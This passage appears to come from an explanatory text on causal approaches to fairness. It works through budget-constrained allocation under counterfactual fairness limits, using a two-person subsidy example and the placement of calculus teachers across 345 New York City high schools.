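Interventions that keep both groups in the network, such as assigning the attribute at random at its actual share or changing one person at a time, are easier to defend. If one worker in the town changes from $s=0$ to $s=1$, there are 51 preferred candidates for 50 good jobs. The worker's expected income rises by 20 × 50/51 ≈ 19.6, and the other workers lose the same amount in total. The own effect on the score is therefore about 0.196, which reveals the discrimination without requiring a society with only one group.

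### Changing schools instead of attributes

*Causal Interventions for Fairness* takes a different approach, which is to choose policies that someone could really carry out. A decision-maker with a limited budget decides who receives help, such as a housing subsidy or a new teacher, and the help can affect neighbours too. Write $z_i=1$ if person $i$ receives it, $\mathbf{z}$ for the whole allocation, $a_i$ for the person's protected attribute and $B$ for the budget. The aim is to maximise the total expected benefit,

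$$\max_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_i E[Y_i(a_i, \mathbf{z})] \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i z_i \le B,$$

subject to a limit $\tau$ on how much anyone benefits from their own attribute:

$$E[Y_i(a_i, \mathbf{z})] - E[Y_i(a', \mathbf{z})] < \tau \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a'$$

All of these averages also take account of the person's observed features.

The paper illustrates the method with two people and one subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with better transport. The subsidy adds 100 (in thousands of dollars) to a person's income over ten years, plus another 50 if the person belongs to the majority. If a majority member moves away, a person who stays behind loses 10. Suppose both people would otherwise earn 200:

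| Who gets the subsidy | Majority member earns | Minority member earns | Total | Majority member's benefit from race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 350 | 190 | 540 | 50 |
| Minority member | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0 |

Without the constraint, the subsidy goes to the majority member, because that gives the larger total. With a limit of 40, it must go to the minority member. The minority member would have earned 350 in the majority, so a limit on the absolute difference would rule out this allocation too. *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the paper, therefore limits only the benefit from one's attribute, not the disadvantage.

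The constraint does not cover every effect of race in this example. The person who stays loses 10 only if the person who moves belongs to the majority, but the constraint on the first person's income never changes the second person's race.

Both versions apply the method to 345 high schools in New York City. The imagined policy pays for calculus teachers at 25 schools to raise the share of students who take college entrance exams. Students can often take classes at nearby schools, so a teacher at one school can also benefit others. In the model, each school can benefit from the five nearest schools, with more weight on closer ones. In the 2019 version, the unconstrained allocation sends 23 of the 25 teachers to majority-white schools. Under a strict limit, they go to majority-black and majority-Hispanic schools instead.

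These results are recommendations from a fitted model. They don't show what the policy would achieve, because no school received a teacher. But an education department could test the policy's effects by assigning teachers to schools at random, which it couldn't do with race.

The method still relies on hypothetical changes of race in its constraint. To find the largest possible benefit from race, Kusner and colleagues compare each school with versions of itself in which all students are black, all are Hispanic or all are white. This invites the same objections as the global criterion, though for one school at a time. However, their framework also accepts constraints and goals that do not require a counterfactual race, such as parity between groups or the best outcomes for minority students alone.

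Sometimes no allocation can meet the constraint, for example when the limit is below one but belonging to the majority adds one unit to a person's outcome whatever the policy does. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* attributes this to ineffective policies, which a better algorithm cannot fix.

Choosing real policies also addresses harm that a fair classifier can leave in place or increase. Kusner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu and others, which found that predictions with a fairness constraint can have worse consequences than an ordinary classifier's. For example, if a lender approves more people who then default, the defaults damage their credit records and can strain their relatives' finances. A lender could use the same method to choose which borrowers get a payment holiday, counting the benefit to their relatives, but it would still need a separate rule for scoring new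 applicants.
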